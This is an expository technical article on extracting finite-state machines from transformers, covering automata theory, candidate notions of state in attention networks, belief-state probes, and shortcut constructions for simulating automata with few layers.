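# Extracting Finite-State Machines from Transformers

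## What is a finite-state machine, and what does a transformer do instead of updating a state?

A finite-state machine is a mathematical model of a computer with a fixed amount of memory. It reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a limited number of states. The next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol. A transformer, the neural network architecture behind modern large language models, can instead draw on everything that came before at each position. Extracting a finite-state machine from a transformer means finding a machine that gives the same answers as the trained network. A small machine can be drawn as a diagram of circles and arrows, which is much easier to understand than a table of network weights. Most of the research uses regular languages, sets of strings for which the experimenter knows the right machine in advance.

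### Strings, states and machines

An alphabet, written Σ, is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. The binary alphabet {0, 1} is the usual choice. A prefix is the part of a string read so far, and the empty string ε is a prefix of every string. A language is any set of strings.

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, consists of an alphabet Σ, a finite set Q of states, a start state q_0, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ. For each state and symbol, δ gives exactly one next state. The DFA accepts a string if reading it from the start state ends in an accepting state. A language is regular if some DFA accepts all of its strings and no others. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) informally describes regular languages as those recognisable with memory that does not grow with the length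 of the string.

For example, Parity is the set of binary strings with an odd number of ones. Its DFA has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", and "odd" is the accepting state. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. On the string 10110, the first 1 moves the machine to "odd", the 0 keeps it there, the next 1 returns it to "even", the third 1 moves it to "odd" again, and the final 0 changes nothing. The machine therefore accepts the string, which has three ones. The state depends only on whether the number of ones read so far is even or odd, not on their positions or exact number.

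The one-step map δ takes a single symbol, while the extended transition function δ̂ takes a whole string at once and gives the state the machine reaches. It is defined recursively by δ̂(q, ε) = q and δ̂(q, wσ) = δ(δ̂(q, w), σ), for a string w followed by a symbol σ. For example, δ̂("even", 10110) = "odd". The distinction between δ and δ̂ matters a good deal for a transformer, though for a DFA either function determines the other.

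A Moore machine generalizes a DFA by giving each state an arbitrary output label instead of only accept or reject. It outputs the label of its current state after reading each symbol, so it turns a string into a sequence of labels. With the state names as labels, the Parity machine turns 10110 into odd, odd, even, odd, odd.

### Prefixes that no continuation tells apart

One can define the states of the smallest DFA for a language from the language alone. Two prefixes are equivalent if, whatever string one appends to both, either both results belong to the language or neither does. For Parity, any two prefixes that each have an odd number of ones are equivalent, such as 10 and 111.

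Two prefixes can both be in a language, or both be outside it, and still not be equivalent, because appending the same string to each can give different results. For example, First is the language of binary strings that start with a 1. Neither the empty string ε nor 0 belongs to First, but appending a 1 to each gives 1, which belongs, and 01, which does not. First therefore has three classes of equivalent prefixes: the empty string, the strings that start with 1, and the strings that start with 0.

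The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes of equivalent prefixes, and that the number of classes equals the number of states in its smallest DFA. The consequence that matters for extraction, which Park and Choi (2026) draw in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, is that each state preserves only the distinctions needed to determine future acceptance. If two prefixes reach the same state, any other differences between them have no effect on which continuations are accepted.

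The theorem also shows which languages have no DFA. One example is the language of balanced brackets with unlimited nesting, where 0 is an opening bracket and 1 is a closing one. The prefixes 0, 00, 000 and so on are pairwise inequivalent, because adding i closing brackets completes only the prefix with i opening brackets. The language therefore has infinitely many equivalence classes and is not regular. If the nesting depth is bounded, the language is regular.

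### The example languages

A small set of languages recurs throughout the research. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, use most of those in the first six rows of the table. The remaining rows list the Tomita grammars, seven binary languages that have been the standard test for extraction from recurrent networks. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) defines all seven over {0, 1}. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) uses both the Tomita grammars and bounded bracket languages with transformers. In the patterns, a star means "repeat zero or more times".

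| Language | Strings that belong to it | States in the smallest DFA | Star-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones (also Tomita 1) | `1*`, nothing but ones | 2 | yes |
| First | strings that start with 1 | 3 | yes |
| Parity | an odd number of ones | 2 | no |
| D_k, bounded Dyck | balanced brackets, at most k deep | k + 2 | yes |
| G_n, grid | walks on n squares that end on the first square | n | yes |
| Length modulo q | strings of zeros whose length is a multiple of q | q | no, for q of 2 or more |
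| Tomita 2 | `(10)*` | 3 | yes |
| Tomita 3 | no odd run of ones followed directly by an odd run of zeros | 5 | no |
| Tomita 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 | yes |
| Tomita 5 | an even number of zeros and an even number of ones | 4 | no |
| Tomita 6 | ones minus zeros is a multiple of 3 | 3 | no |
| Tomita 7 | `0*1*0*1*` | 5 | yes |

Several of these counts include a garbage state, a non-accepting state with no way out. In Ones, a single 0 sends the machine there. Merrill and Tsilivis don't count this state, so their figures for grammars 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 are one lower than those in the table. For example, they give one state for Tomita 1 and three for Tomita 4.

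The bracket and grid languages have similar state machines. In D_k, the state is the current depth, from 0 to k, plus a garbage state for strings that have closed too many brackets or nested too deep. D_1 is `(01)*`, and D_2 is `(0(01)*1)*`. In G_n, a walker starts on the first of n squares in a row. A 0 moves it one square away from the start, a 1 moves it one square back, and a step past either end leaves it in place. On three squares, the string 0001 moves the walker to the second square and then the third, where it stays for the third 0 before the 1 moves it back to the second. G_(k+1) is thus D_k without the garbage state, and the steps that led there now leave the state unchanged. The 2024 version of Adriaensen and Maene's paper numbers the grid languages one lower than the 2025 version, so its G_1 is the walk on two squares, called G_2 here.

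A regular language is star-free if one can build it from single symbols and the empty string using union, concatenation and complement, without the star operation, which allows unlimited repetition. Ones is star-free, even though it is usually written with a star, because it is the complement of the set of strings that contain a 0. Parity is not star-free because its machine has to count in a cycle.

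### Networks that do update a state

A recurrent neural network has the same layout as a DFA. It keeps a vector h_t, its hidden state, and updates it at every symbol x_t with one fixed function:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

In the simplest version, which Merrill and Tsilivis use, f multiplies the old vector and the vector for the new symbol by learned matrices, adds the results and squashes every coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. A classifier turns h_t into an answer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) observe in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* that such a network is already a deterministic state machine, though possibly one with infinitely many states. Extracting a finite machine therefore means deciding which hidden vectors count as the same state. Training sometimes leaves all d coordinates close to −1 or 1. The vectors then form at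 most 2^d clusters, which can be treated as states, and f acts as the transition function between them.

Extraction began with these networks. Cleeremans and colleagues concluded in 1989 that clusters of hidden vectors can represent the states of the automaton that generated the training strings. In the early 1990s Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned that observation into a procedure. They divided the range of each of N neurons into q equal parts, which cuts the hidden space into q^N boxes. Each box that the network visited became a state, each symbol that led from one box to another became a transition, and a standard minimisation algorithm then removed the redundant states. They recovered a randomly generated ten-state machine exactly from networks trained on it, although the networks still made errors, usually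 on under 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, explored the boxes breadth-first from the initial state, which avoids processing the many boxes the network never enters. Even so, the number of boxes becomes enormous for networks with hundreds of neurons, and the experimenter has to fix the grid before extraction starts. In a 2018 conference paper, Weiss and colleagues added query learning. They used the network to answer the questions of L*, an algorithm that learns a DFA by asking about strings and candidate machines, and divided the hidden space further only when a specific input showed that the division was too coarse. In the journal version, *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (extended Version)*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2024) report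 cases where a small DFA describes the target language but the extracted one is large and complicated. Those networks looked perfect but had failed to learn the intended rule, and extraction found strings that they misclassified.

### What a transformer does instead

A transformer keeps one vector per position, so it has no single h_t to divide up. Each vector starts as the embedding of the symbol at that position, and a fixed number of layers then revise all the vectors in turn. Each layer consists of attention, which mixes information across positions, and a small feedforward network, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector, and the running sum at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an output layer converts the vector at each position into scores for the possible labels or next symbols.

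Attention is the only one of these operations that lets one position affect another, as Laus, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, stress in their account of the architecture. In every layer, three learned matrices turn the vector at position i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. For position t, the layer takes the dot product of q_t with the key of each position up to t, and converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

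a_ti = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_(j≤t) exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. The result is the weighted average Σ_(i≤t) a_ti v_i, which another learned matrix maps back into the residual stream. The sum stops at t because of the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Most transformers run several such computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. A weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms, so designers usually supply the positions separately. To encode position, Adriaensen and Maene rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on it.

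Because of the causal mask, a new symbol leaves the vectors at earlier positions unchanged, so software can store their keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Each new symbol adds a key and a value in every layer. A standard cache overwrites nothing, so it grows in proportion to the length of the prefix. The one-layer models of Adriaensen and Maene have a residual stream 16 numbers wide. If their four heads share that width equally, as is usual, the cache for a string of 1,000 symbols holds about 32,000 numbers, whereas the smallest DFA for Parity needs one bit to record its current state.

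*Transformer-FSQ* (2026) notes that recurrent designs compress the history into a state of fixed size, but lose the individually addressable record of each past symbol that attention relies on. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats the entire cache as a state, which is correct because the cache and the next symbol together determine the next cache. But the cache grows with every symbol, so the number of possible states is not finite, and extracting a DFA requires finding a smaller state.

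If two prefixes bring a recurrent network to the same h_t, it treats every continuation of them identically, because h_t is all it carries forward. In a transformer, the prefixes 1 and 111 leave caches of different sizes even though they are equivalent for Parity, so only training can make the later outputs agree. A recurrent network repeatedly applies a one-step update of the same form as δ, whereas a transformer that solves the task computes the extended transition function δ̂(q_0, ·) from the whole prefix at each position.

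### Three training tasks, one machine

Researchers train transformers on regular languages using three main tasks, and for a while this made their results hard to compare. Adriaensen and Maene argue that all three tasks amount to simulating a Moore machine and differ only in their labels. In each task, the transformer receives a string and must produce the correct label at every position.

In membership prediction, the label is whether the prefix read so far belongs to the language. In state prediction, it is the state the target DFA has reached. In next-symbol prediction, which Adriaensen and Maene call next character prediction, it is the set of symbols that may come next. A symbol may come next if the string can then be completed to one in the language, and an extra end marker is valid if the string could end there. The language D_1 contains the empty string, 01, 0101 and so on. Its DFA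 has three states, and their labels in each task are as follows.

| State of D_1 | A prefix that reaches it | Membership | State | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the brackets (start) | 01 | accept | outside | 0 or the end |
| Inside a bracket | 0 | reject | inside | 1 |
| Garbage | 011 | reject | garbage | nothing |

Given the string 0110, a transformer should therefore output reject, accept, reject, reject under the first task. Under the second, it should output inside, outside, garbage, garbage. Under the third, it should output {1}, then {0, end}, then the empty set twice. The machine's circles and arrows are the same in all three tasks.

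The types of label differ in how much of the machine they reveal. State labels reveal all of it, but the experimenter must already know the target machine to write them. Membership labels reveal the least. In D_1, the prefixes 0 and 1 both get "reject", although 0 is inside a bracket and 1 is already garbage. The labels differ only after one more symbol, when 01 gets "accept" and 11 gets "reject". Next-symbol labels lie in between. They separate all the states of D_1 and D_2, but in D_3 prefixes at depth one and depth two both allow 0 or 1 next, so the network again has to distinguish two states that have the same label.

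## What could count as the state when attention reads the whole prefix?

The hidden state h_t of a recurrent network determines the output, summarises everything about the past that matters for later outputs, and serves as an input to the next step. The state of a DFA has the same three roles. In a transformer, different objects fill these roles, so it is less obvious what should count as the state.

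An activation expresses a state if one can determine the state from it. It carries the state if, in addition, the network uses that activation when processing later positions. The vector h_t both expresses and carries the state.

### The candidates

One candidate for the state is the class of equivalent prefixes, which can be defined without looking inside the network. As in the definition for languages, two prefixes are equivalent for a transformer if its outputs agree on every continuation. If the transformer has learned a language perfectly, its classes match those of the language, but a transformer that makes mistakes may have more classes, or infinitely many. A prefix's class is enough to determine the transformer's outputs for any continuation. However, the class describes behaviour and is not a vector in the network, so the network cannot use it as an input.

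Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the final activation as the state. It determines the output through one affine transformation and a softmax, much as h_t does in a recurrent network. Whether it also summarises the past depends on the training labels. In state prediction, every state has its own label, so a transformer that is always right must give different final activations to prefixes that reach different states. In membership prediction, different states can share a label, so a transformer can be always right without separating them. For D_1, it could give the prefixes 0 and 1 the same final activation, because both are labelled "reject" although they reach different states.

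The final activation cannot carry a state, which follows from the architecture. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, write out what layer l does at position t. Let x_t^l be the vector that enters the layer, and let q_t^l, k_t^l and v_t^l be its query, key and value. The layer appends the key and the value to its part of the cache, then attends to the result:

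K_t^l = (K_(t−1)^l, k_t^l) and V_t^l = (V_(t−1)^l, v_t^l)

x_t^(l+1) = FF^l(Attn^l(q_t^l, K_t^l, V_t^l))

Here FF is the feedforward network. At later positions, layer l therefore reads keys and values computed from the layer's input, not its output. The output of layer l gets its own key and value in layer l + 1. The last layer's output gets neither, so no later position reads it, and replacing it with random numbers would not change any later output. Text generation is a partial exception, because the software feeds the symbol chosen from the final activation back in as the next input. This does not happen when a transformer classifies a given string.

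Middle-layer activations can carry a state, since the next layer turns them into keys and values that later positions can read. Each time the state passes to a later position it moves up one layer, so a fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of these steps in a row. A middle-layer activation also affects the output only through the layers above it, and may hold only part of the state. Patching experiments, which swap activations between inputs, can test whether later positions use the activation. A one-layer transformer has no middle layers. Its keys and values come straight from the embeddings, so each depends only on a single symbol and its position.

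Zhang, Wei and Sun, in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, study a different architecture, the bidirectional encoder. It has no causal mask, so every position attends to the whole string. A classifier reads the last-layer vector of a special summary token at the front of the string. This vector determines the output, like the final activation of a causal transformer. But when the string grows by one symbol, the vectors at all the earlier positions can change, so the network has to process the longer string from the beginning, without carrying over a cache or anything else from the shorter prefix.

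The remaining candidate is the key-value cache of a causal transformer. Oren and colleagues show that such a transformer is formally a recurrent network whose hidden state is a matrix with one row per symbol. This matrix and the next symbol together determine the next output. However, the matrix contains far too much to be a good summary of the prefix, because its size depends on the prefix's length, even among equivalent prefixes.

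| Candidate | Determines the output? | Summarises the past? | Do later steps read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of equivalent prefixes | yes | yes, by definition | no, it is not a vector |
| Final activation | yes | only if the labels require it | never |
| Middle-layer activations | through the layers above | perhaps in part | they can |
| Summary token of an encoder | yes | only if the labels require it | never |
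| Key-value cache | together with the next symbol | yes, with much that is irrelevant | yes |

Language models often do not need the whole cache. Oren and colleagues limited it to k entries and, whenever it was full, dropped the entry with the lowest attention score. On full-length books cut into chunks of 4,096 tokens, three models of about seven billion parameters stayed within 0.4 points of their full-cache perplexity (a measure of prediction error) with an eighth of the cache. A question-answering benchmark required half. A cache of bounded size still has far too many possible states to draw as a finite-state machine. This way of shrinking it would also work badly for Parity, because in a one-layer transformer without position encodings, dropping the entry for a single 1 leaves exactly the cache of a prefix with the opposite parity.

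### Two prefixes of Parity

The prefixes 1 and 10110 both have an odd number of ones, so they are equivalent for Parity. We can take as an example an idealised one-layer transformer that reads each prefix after a start marker, which Adriaensen and Maene also use. Its single attention head weights every position equally. The value vector is (1, 0) for the marker, (0, 1) for a 1 and (0, 0) for a 0, and the head outputs the average of these vectors over all positions. Dividing the output's second coordinate by its first gives the number of ones, and the feedforward network determines whether that number is odd. A feedforward network of fixed size can do this only up to some length, but that is enough for this example.

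| Prefix | Entries in the cache | Average value | Number of ones | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | odd |
| 10110 | 6 | (1/6, 3/6) | 3 | odd |
| 11 | 3 | (1/3, 2/3) | 2 | even |
| 101101 | 7 | (1/7, 4/7) | 4 | even |

If the feedforward network removes everything except the parity, the final activations for 1 and 10110 are identical. Their caches still differ in length, with two entries for 1 and six for 10110, and no entry in either cache stores "odd". When another 1 arrives, the transformer averages over three entries in one case and seven in the other, computes the counts 2 and 4, and outputs "even" for both. The output changes from odd to even as the DFA requires, but no operation inside the network takes "odd" as its input, whereas the DFA updates that state directly.

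### Does a transformer have state transitions?

Extraction researchers disagree about how to describe this. Zhang, Wei and Sun write that there is no real "representation transition" when a new symbol arrives, because the network processes the whole sequence at once. In their view, treating the summary vectors as successive states is a simulation rather than an account of how the transformer works. To obtain a machine anyway, they define a deterministic continuous-state automaton, which is like a DFA except that its states are vectors, and use it to approximate the transformer.

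The summary vectors can be the states of such an automaton only if any two prefixes with the same vector still have matching vectors after the same symbol is added to both. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because the next vector may depend on more than the current vector and the new symbol. Zhang, Wei and Sun also call the transformer's processing non-deterministic, because position encodings give the same symbol a different embedding at each position. That use of the word is confusing, since the same string always produces the same vector.

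Adriaensen and Maene object to calling transformers stateless. They argue that a transformer must simulate a state to recognise a regular language, and can do so by computing the extended transition function. The forward pass maps a whole prefix w to a final activation that represents δ̂(q_0, w), and the output layer acts as the Moore machine's output function. They agree that a transformer has no recurrent connections to implement the one-step function δ.

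The two claims are therefore compatible. Zhang, Wei and Sun deny that the network applies δ, Adriaensen and Maene assert that it computes δ̂, and the idealised Parity transformer fits both descriptions. If a transformer computes δ̂ correctly, we can recover δ by running the transformer on w and on wσ and recording the two states. If it makes mistakes, two prefixes that appear to reach the same state may lead to different states after the same symbol, and the recorded transitions then contradict each other. The two groups disagree on the practical question of whether extraction needs a surrogate RNN to supply the missing transitions.

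Adriaensen and Maene's "must" is too strong for some training tasks. In membership prediction, a transformer has to produce the state's label, which it can sometimes do without working out the state. For example, it could recognise D_1 by accepting the empty string and any string that starts with 0, ends with 1 and has no two equal symbols in a row. This transformer would always be right, but it wouldn't need a vector that distinguishes "inside a bracket" from "garbage". Adriaensen and Maene test the accuracy of their extraction on state prediction, where this problem does not arise.

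### Transformers that reduce to a finite machine

Defining states by behaviour alone leaves open whether a given transformer has finitely many of them. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove that it does under these assumptions:

- Every number in the computation comes from a fixed finite set, however long the input is, and the network rounds the result of every operation to that set.
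- Attention uses the softmax, and each position attends only to strictly earlier positions, not to itself.
- There are no position encodings and no layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include.

They show that each such transformer has a smallest Mealy machine, which is unique apart from the names of its states. A Mealy machine is like a Moore machine, except that its output depends on both the current state and the symbol it is reading. Let T_u(z) be the outputs the transformer gives along a continuation z after reading the prefix u. Two prefixes u and v reach the same state exactly when T_u(z) = T_v(z) for every z. This is the Myhill–Nerode relation, applied to the transformer's outputs instead of a target language.

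The proof relies on rounding, which leaves only finitely many numbers, so each computation at a single position is a lookup in a finite table. A head's output depends on the current query and on how many earlier positions had each combination of key and value. Beyond some threshold r, larger counts make no difference, because a sum with too many positive terms overflows. A state of the machine therefore only has to record which of a finite list of facts are true, such as "at least three earlier positions had this key and this value". Merging the states that have the same future outputs gives the smallest machine.

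Once such a fact becomes true, it stays true. Henry and colleagues give the intuition in terms of the cache, from which nothing can be removed after it has been added. The machine can therefore stay in a state, but can never return to one it has left. For a transformer with L layers and an alphabet of |Σ| symbols, they show that the number of state changes on any string, however long, is at most

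C(rL + |Σ|, |Σ|) − 1

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The machine for Parity changes state at every 1 and keeps returning to the same two states, so no transformer that meets these assumptions recognises Parity at all lengths. The same argument rules out the bounded Dyck languages and the grid languages with three or more squares. On two squares, the last symbol alone determines where the walker stands, so a Mealy machine needs only one state. The machines for Ones, First and Tomita 7 never return to a state they have left, so they are compatible with the theorem.

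The result shows that a cache can keep growing while the set of states stays finite. It does not directly cover the transformers from which researchers have extracted machines. Those of Adriaensen and Maene, for example, use rotary position encodings and layer normalisation, and Henry and colleagues note that rotary encodings are hard to capture in theory. Henry and colleagues do extend the analysis to heads that see only the last W positions, as a simplified stand-in for position information. The machine's state must then also include the last L·W symbols, but the number of states stays finite. The bounds on the machine's size depend on how many numbers the network can represent, and at ordinary precision they are far too large to guarantee a machine small enough to draw.

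### The lifted state hypothesis

Exact agreement on every continuation is a strict requirement for a large language model, so Park and Choi propose a looser notion. They choose a computation, such as assigning a label, and a range of contexts. Two inputs belong to the same computation-relative type if the model treats them alike for that computation in all of those contexts. The lifted state hypothesis is that the model reuses a common component, which they call a lifted state, for inputs of the same type. The name comes from lifted probabilistic inference, a family of methods that do one calculation for a group of interchangeable individuals.

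Formally, a lifted state is a pair (z_k, φ_k) of a filter and a value. An input e has a representation q(e), and the filter determines how strongly the input activates the state:

a_k(e) = σ(z_k · q(e))

The model's internal vector is then the sum of the values φ_k, each weighted by its a_k(e), plus a remainder specific to the input. Here σ is an increasing function, not a symbol of the alphabet. An input can activate several lifted states at once, each to a different degree, and the decomposition need not be unique. Park and Choi contrast this with a DFA, which is in exactly one state, and that state contains everything relevant about the prefix. A lifted state contributes to the output, but it does not have to do the other two jobs, summarising the past and being available to later steps.

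If the hypothesis is right, it will be hard to change a model's response to one input without changing its responses to others that share the same state. To test this, Park and Choi taught models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families arbitrary labels for whole numbers. In the first stage, even numbers and multiples of 5 were "positive" and multiples of 3 were "negative", with multiples of 4 held back. The models mostly extended "positive" to the multiples of 4. In the second stage, they learned that multiples of 4 are "negative", while the training data repeated examples from the other groups with their old labels. Accuracy rose on the multiples of 4 but fell on the other even numbers, generally by more than on the multiples of 5. This happened both when training changed the models' weights and when the examples were only in the prompt.

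Park and Choi also compared activations inside five of the models. During the first stage, the multiples of 4 and the other even numbers generally moved further apart, but they stayed closer to each other than to the control groups. This relative closeness fell once the second stage began. Park and Choi call this analysis descriptive and acknowledge that their experiments do not identify how the model represents lifted states. The results are consistent with a shared component, but also with a model that already represented even numbers similarly before the experiment. The inputs were single numbers, not strings that grow symbol by symbol. The experiment therefore provides evidence about which inputs change together, but very little about what replaces the state of an automaton.

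### Belief states

Another line of research looks for a state that consists of probabilities. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. For each symbol x, a matrix T^(x) gives the probability of emitting x and moving from one given state to another. An observer who sees only the symbols cannot usually be certain of the hidden state. The best such an observer can do is to keep a belief state η, which is a probability for each hidden state, and update it after each symbol:

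η' = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

Here η is a row vector and **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

For example, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts watching partway through and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. After seeing 10, the observer thinks the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. Both beliefs give the next symbol even odds, but they differ about the symbol after that. If the next symbol is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case (010, then 0) and 1 in the second (100, then 1).

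Beliefs are also the states of a machine, because their update rule, like δ, is a deterministic one-step function. A DFA starts in a known state, so the string determines its current state with certainty, whereas a belief spreads probability over several hidden states. There may also be infinitely many beliefs. Mess3, for example, is a process with only three hidden states, but its beliefs form a fractal. Beliefs can also be near to or far from each other, while two states of a DFA are only the same or different. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that two contexts with nearby vectors of this kind must lead to similar predictions about the future.

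Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of such processes, then used linear regression to look for the belief in the residual stream. For Mess3, they found a plane in the 64-dimensional final activations that reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the picture collapsed to a point. They also tested a process called Random-Random-XOR, in which every third bit is the exclusive-or of two random bits. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next symbol. The regression failed on each layer alone, including the last, but succeeded on all the layers together.

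This result fits the distinction between expressing and carrying a state. The final activation has to express only the prediction for the next symbol, so it can lose differences that matter later. Shai and colleagues suggest that an optimal predictor must keep those differences somewhere across the layers at each position. The argument is sound for a recurrent network, which cannot recover what it discards, but they acknowledge that it is much less obvious for a transformer, which can use its cache to look back at earlier symbols and compute the difference when needed. The belief also doesn't have to be readable by linear regression. The same paper cites a hand-built transformer that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without a linear representation of the belief. The experiments did not test whether the trained networks perform the update from one belief to the next.

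Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) later studied full-sized language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models strings of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Replacing the decoded belief with an unrelated one made the models' predictions much worse, so the predictions depend on this part of the activations. However, on four representative processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted only about as accurately as a predictor that uses just the last 4 to 11 symbols.

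A model can reach a high R² without tracking how the hidden state changes. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text with eight hidden states arranged in a ring. Its R² was only about 0.08 higher than that of a control model that had seen the same eight states but had not learned the transitions between them. After enough symbols from one hidden state, the belief puts nearly all its probability on that state, and a model can identify the state from recent text alone. The belief then looks just like the state of an automaton, even if the model has learned no transitions.

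## How can a fixed number of layers work out a state that depends on every earlier symbol?

A DFA takes one step per symbol, so it reads 1,000 symbols in 1,000 consecutive steps. A four-layer transformer has only four rounds of attention for the same string. If it copied the DFA by using one layer per symbol, it would run out of layers after four symbols. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies "shortcuts", which are networks that reproduce a machine's states with a depth that grows more slowly than the string's length. A shortcut can combine the effects of symbols in pairs, or it can count symbols.

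### Combining symbols in pairs

Each symbol acts as a function from states to states. In the grid language G_3, for example, the symbol 0 moves a walker from square 1 to square 2 and from square 2 to square 3, and leaves a walker on square 3 in place. The list (2, 3, 3) records these three destinations in order. The list for the symbol 1 is (1, 1, 2).

A block of symbols is also a function of this kind. Under 01, a walker on square 1 moves to square 2 and back, a walker on square 2 moves to square 3 and back, and a walker on square 3 stays there and then moves to square 2, so the list for 01 is (1, 2, 2). Grouping the symbols differently doesn't change the result as long as they stay in order, so a network can combine all neighbouring pairs at the same time. Repeating this combines the eight symbols of 00011010 in three rounds.

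| Round | Blocks and their functions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 00 = (3, 3, 3), 01 = (1, 2, 2), 10 = (2, 2, 3), 10 = (2, 2, 3) |
| 2 | 0001 = (2, 2, 2), 1010 = (2, 2, 3) |
| 3 | 00011010 = (2, 2, 2) |

The walker starts on square 1, and the first entry of the last list is 2, so it ends on square 2. Following the walk one symbol at a time gives the squares 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, which also ends on square 2. Each round doubles the length of the blocks, so a string of T symbols needs about log₂ T rounds, or ten for 1,000 symbols.

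A transformer has to output a state at every position, not only the last, and the same method can do this if the blocks overlap. After round r, each position holds the function for the last 2^r symbols up to that point, or for the whole prefix if it is shorter. In the next round, the position reads the function stored 2^r places earlier and combines it with its own. After three rounds, position 7 has the function for the first seven symbols and position 8 has the function for all eight, both computed without using the state at the previous position.

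Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate every finite-state machine in this way, with a depth proportional to log T. The lists have one entry per state, so the residual stream needs a width proportional to |Q|, the number of states, and the feedforward network needs a width proportional to |Q|². The limits on width matter because without them, a network of constant depth could memorise the answer to each of the |Σ|^T possible strings.

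### Machines that need only a constant depth

For many machines, the number of layers does not have to grow with the length of the string, T. Liu and colleagues show this for solvable machines, meaning those that can be built from counters that go round a cycle, like the Parity machine, and memory units that keep a value until a symbol overwrites it. These parts form a chain in which each part reads the input and the states of the parts before it. One transformer layer can simulate either kind of part, and the length of the chain depends on the number of states but not on T.

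This rests on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which splits machines into simple parts, much as a whole number splits into primes. A machine is not solvable if its symbols generate a group of permutations that cyclic counters cannot reproduce. The smallest such group is A_5, the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so a machine that is not solvable has at least five states. All the example languages used in extraction research have solvable machines.

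Liu and colleagues' bound on the depth is proportional to |Q|² log |Q| and does not depend on T, but the widths grow exponentially with the number of states, and the feedforward network also widens in proportion to T. For machines that are not solvable, they prove that no constant depth suffices with polynomial width and the usual numerical precision, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. These are classes of problems solvable by circuits of constant and logarithmic depth respectively, and Liu and colleagues conjecture that they differ.

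Grid languages have an even shallower solution, which uses two layers for any number of squares and any string length. It finds the last time the walker stood at either end of the row. Every later step must have moved the walker, because a step blocked by an end would have left it standing there. The walker's current square is therefore that end plus the net number of steps since. In the string 00011010, the walker last stands on an end square after the seventh symbol, on square 1, and the final 0 moves it to square 2.

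These theorems concern what a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights. Liu and colleagues also trained shallow transformers on a wide range of machines and report that ordinary training finds shortcuts, but the learned solutions did badly on strings of lengths not seen in training.

### Counting

Parity needs only one layer, because an attention head can count the ones by averaging and the feedforward network can reduce the count modulo two. The order of the symbols doesn't matter, because applying the functions for 0 and 1 gives the same result in either order. Order also doesn't matter for Length modulo q or for Tomita 5 and 6, because their states depend only on how often each symbol has occurred.

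Counting also suggests why a shortcut can break on longer strings. The feedforward network has to map each possible count to "even" or "odd". If no training string has more than 40 ones, the training data doesn't determine the network's answer for 41. A recurrent network that has learned to flip a bit at each 1 avoids this problem.

Averaging over many positions requires soft attention, which ordinary transformers use. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) study transformers without it in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*. Each head attends only to the position with the highest score, and a fixed rule picks the leftmost or rightmost position in a tie. The masking is strict, so a masked head never attends to its own position, and there are no position encodings. They prove that these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages. Of the example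 languages, they can therefore recognise Ones, First, the bounded Dyck languages, the grid languages and Tomita 2, 4 and 7, but not Parity, Length modulo q for q of 2 or more, or Tomita 3, 5 and 6.

Their construction for D_2 shows how such a transformer can work without computing the DFA's state, which for D_2 is the current nesting depth. Consider the string 0011001011. In the first step, the transformer compares each position with its neighbours and marks every pair made of an opening bracket directly followed by a closing one. This marks symbols 2 and 3, 6 and 7, and 8 and 9. In the next step, it finds the nearest unmarked bracket on either side of each position. The unmarked brackets are 0, 1, 0, 1, so each of these also has a partner, and the transformer accepts the string.

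By Henry and colleagues' theorem, transformers with rounded softmax heads cannot recognize the bounded Dyck languages, because those heads can count earlier entries only up to a limit. Matching brackets requires finding the most recent position of a given kind, which a hard-attention head can do if it breaks ties to the right.

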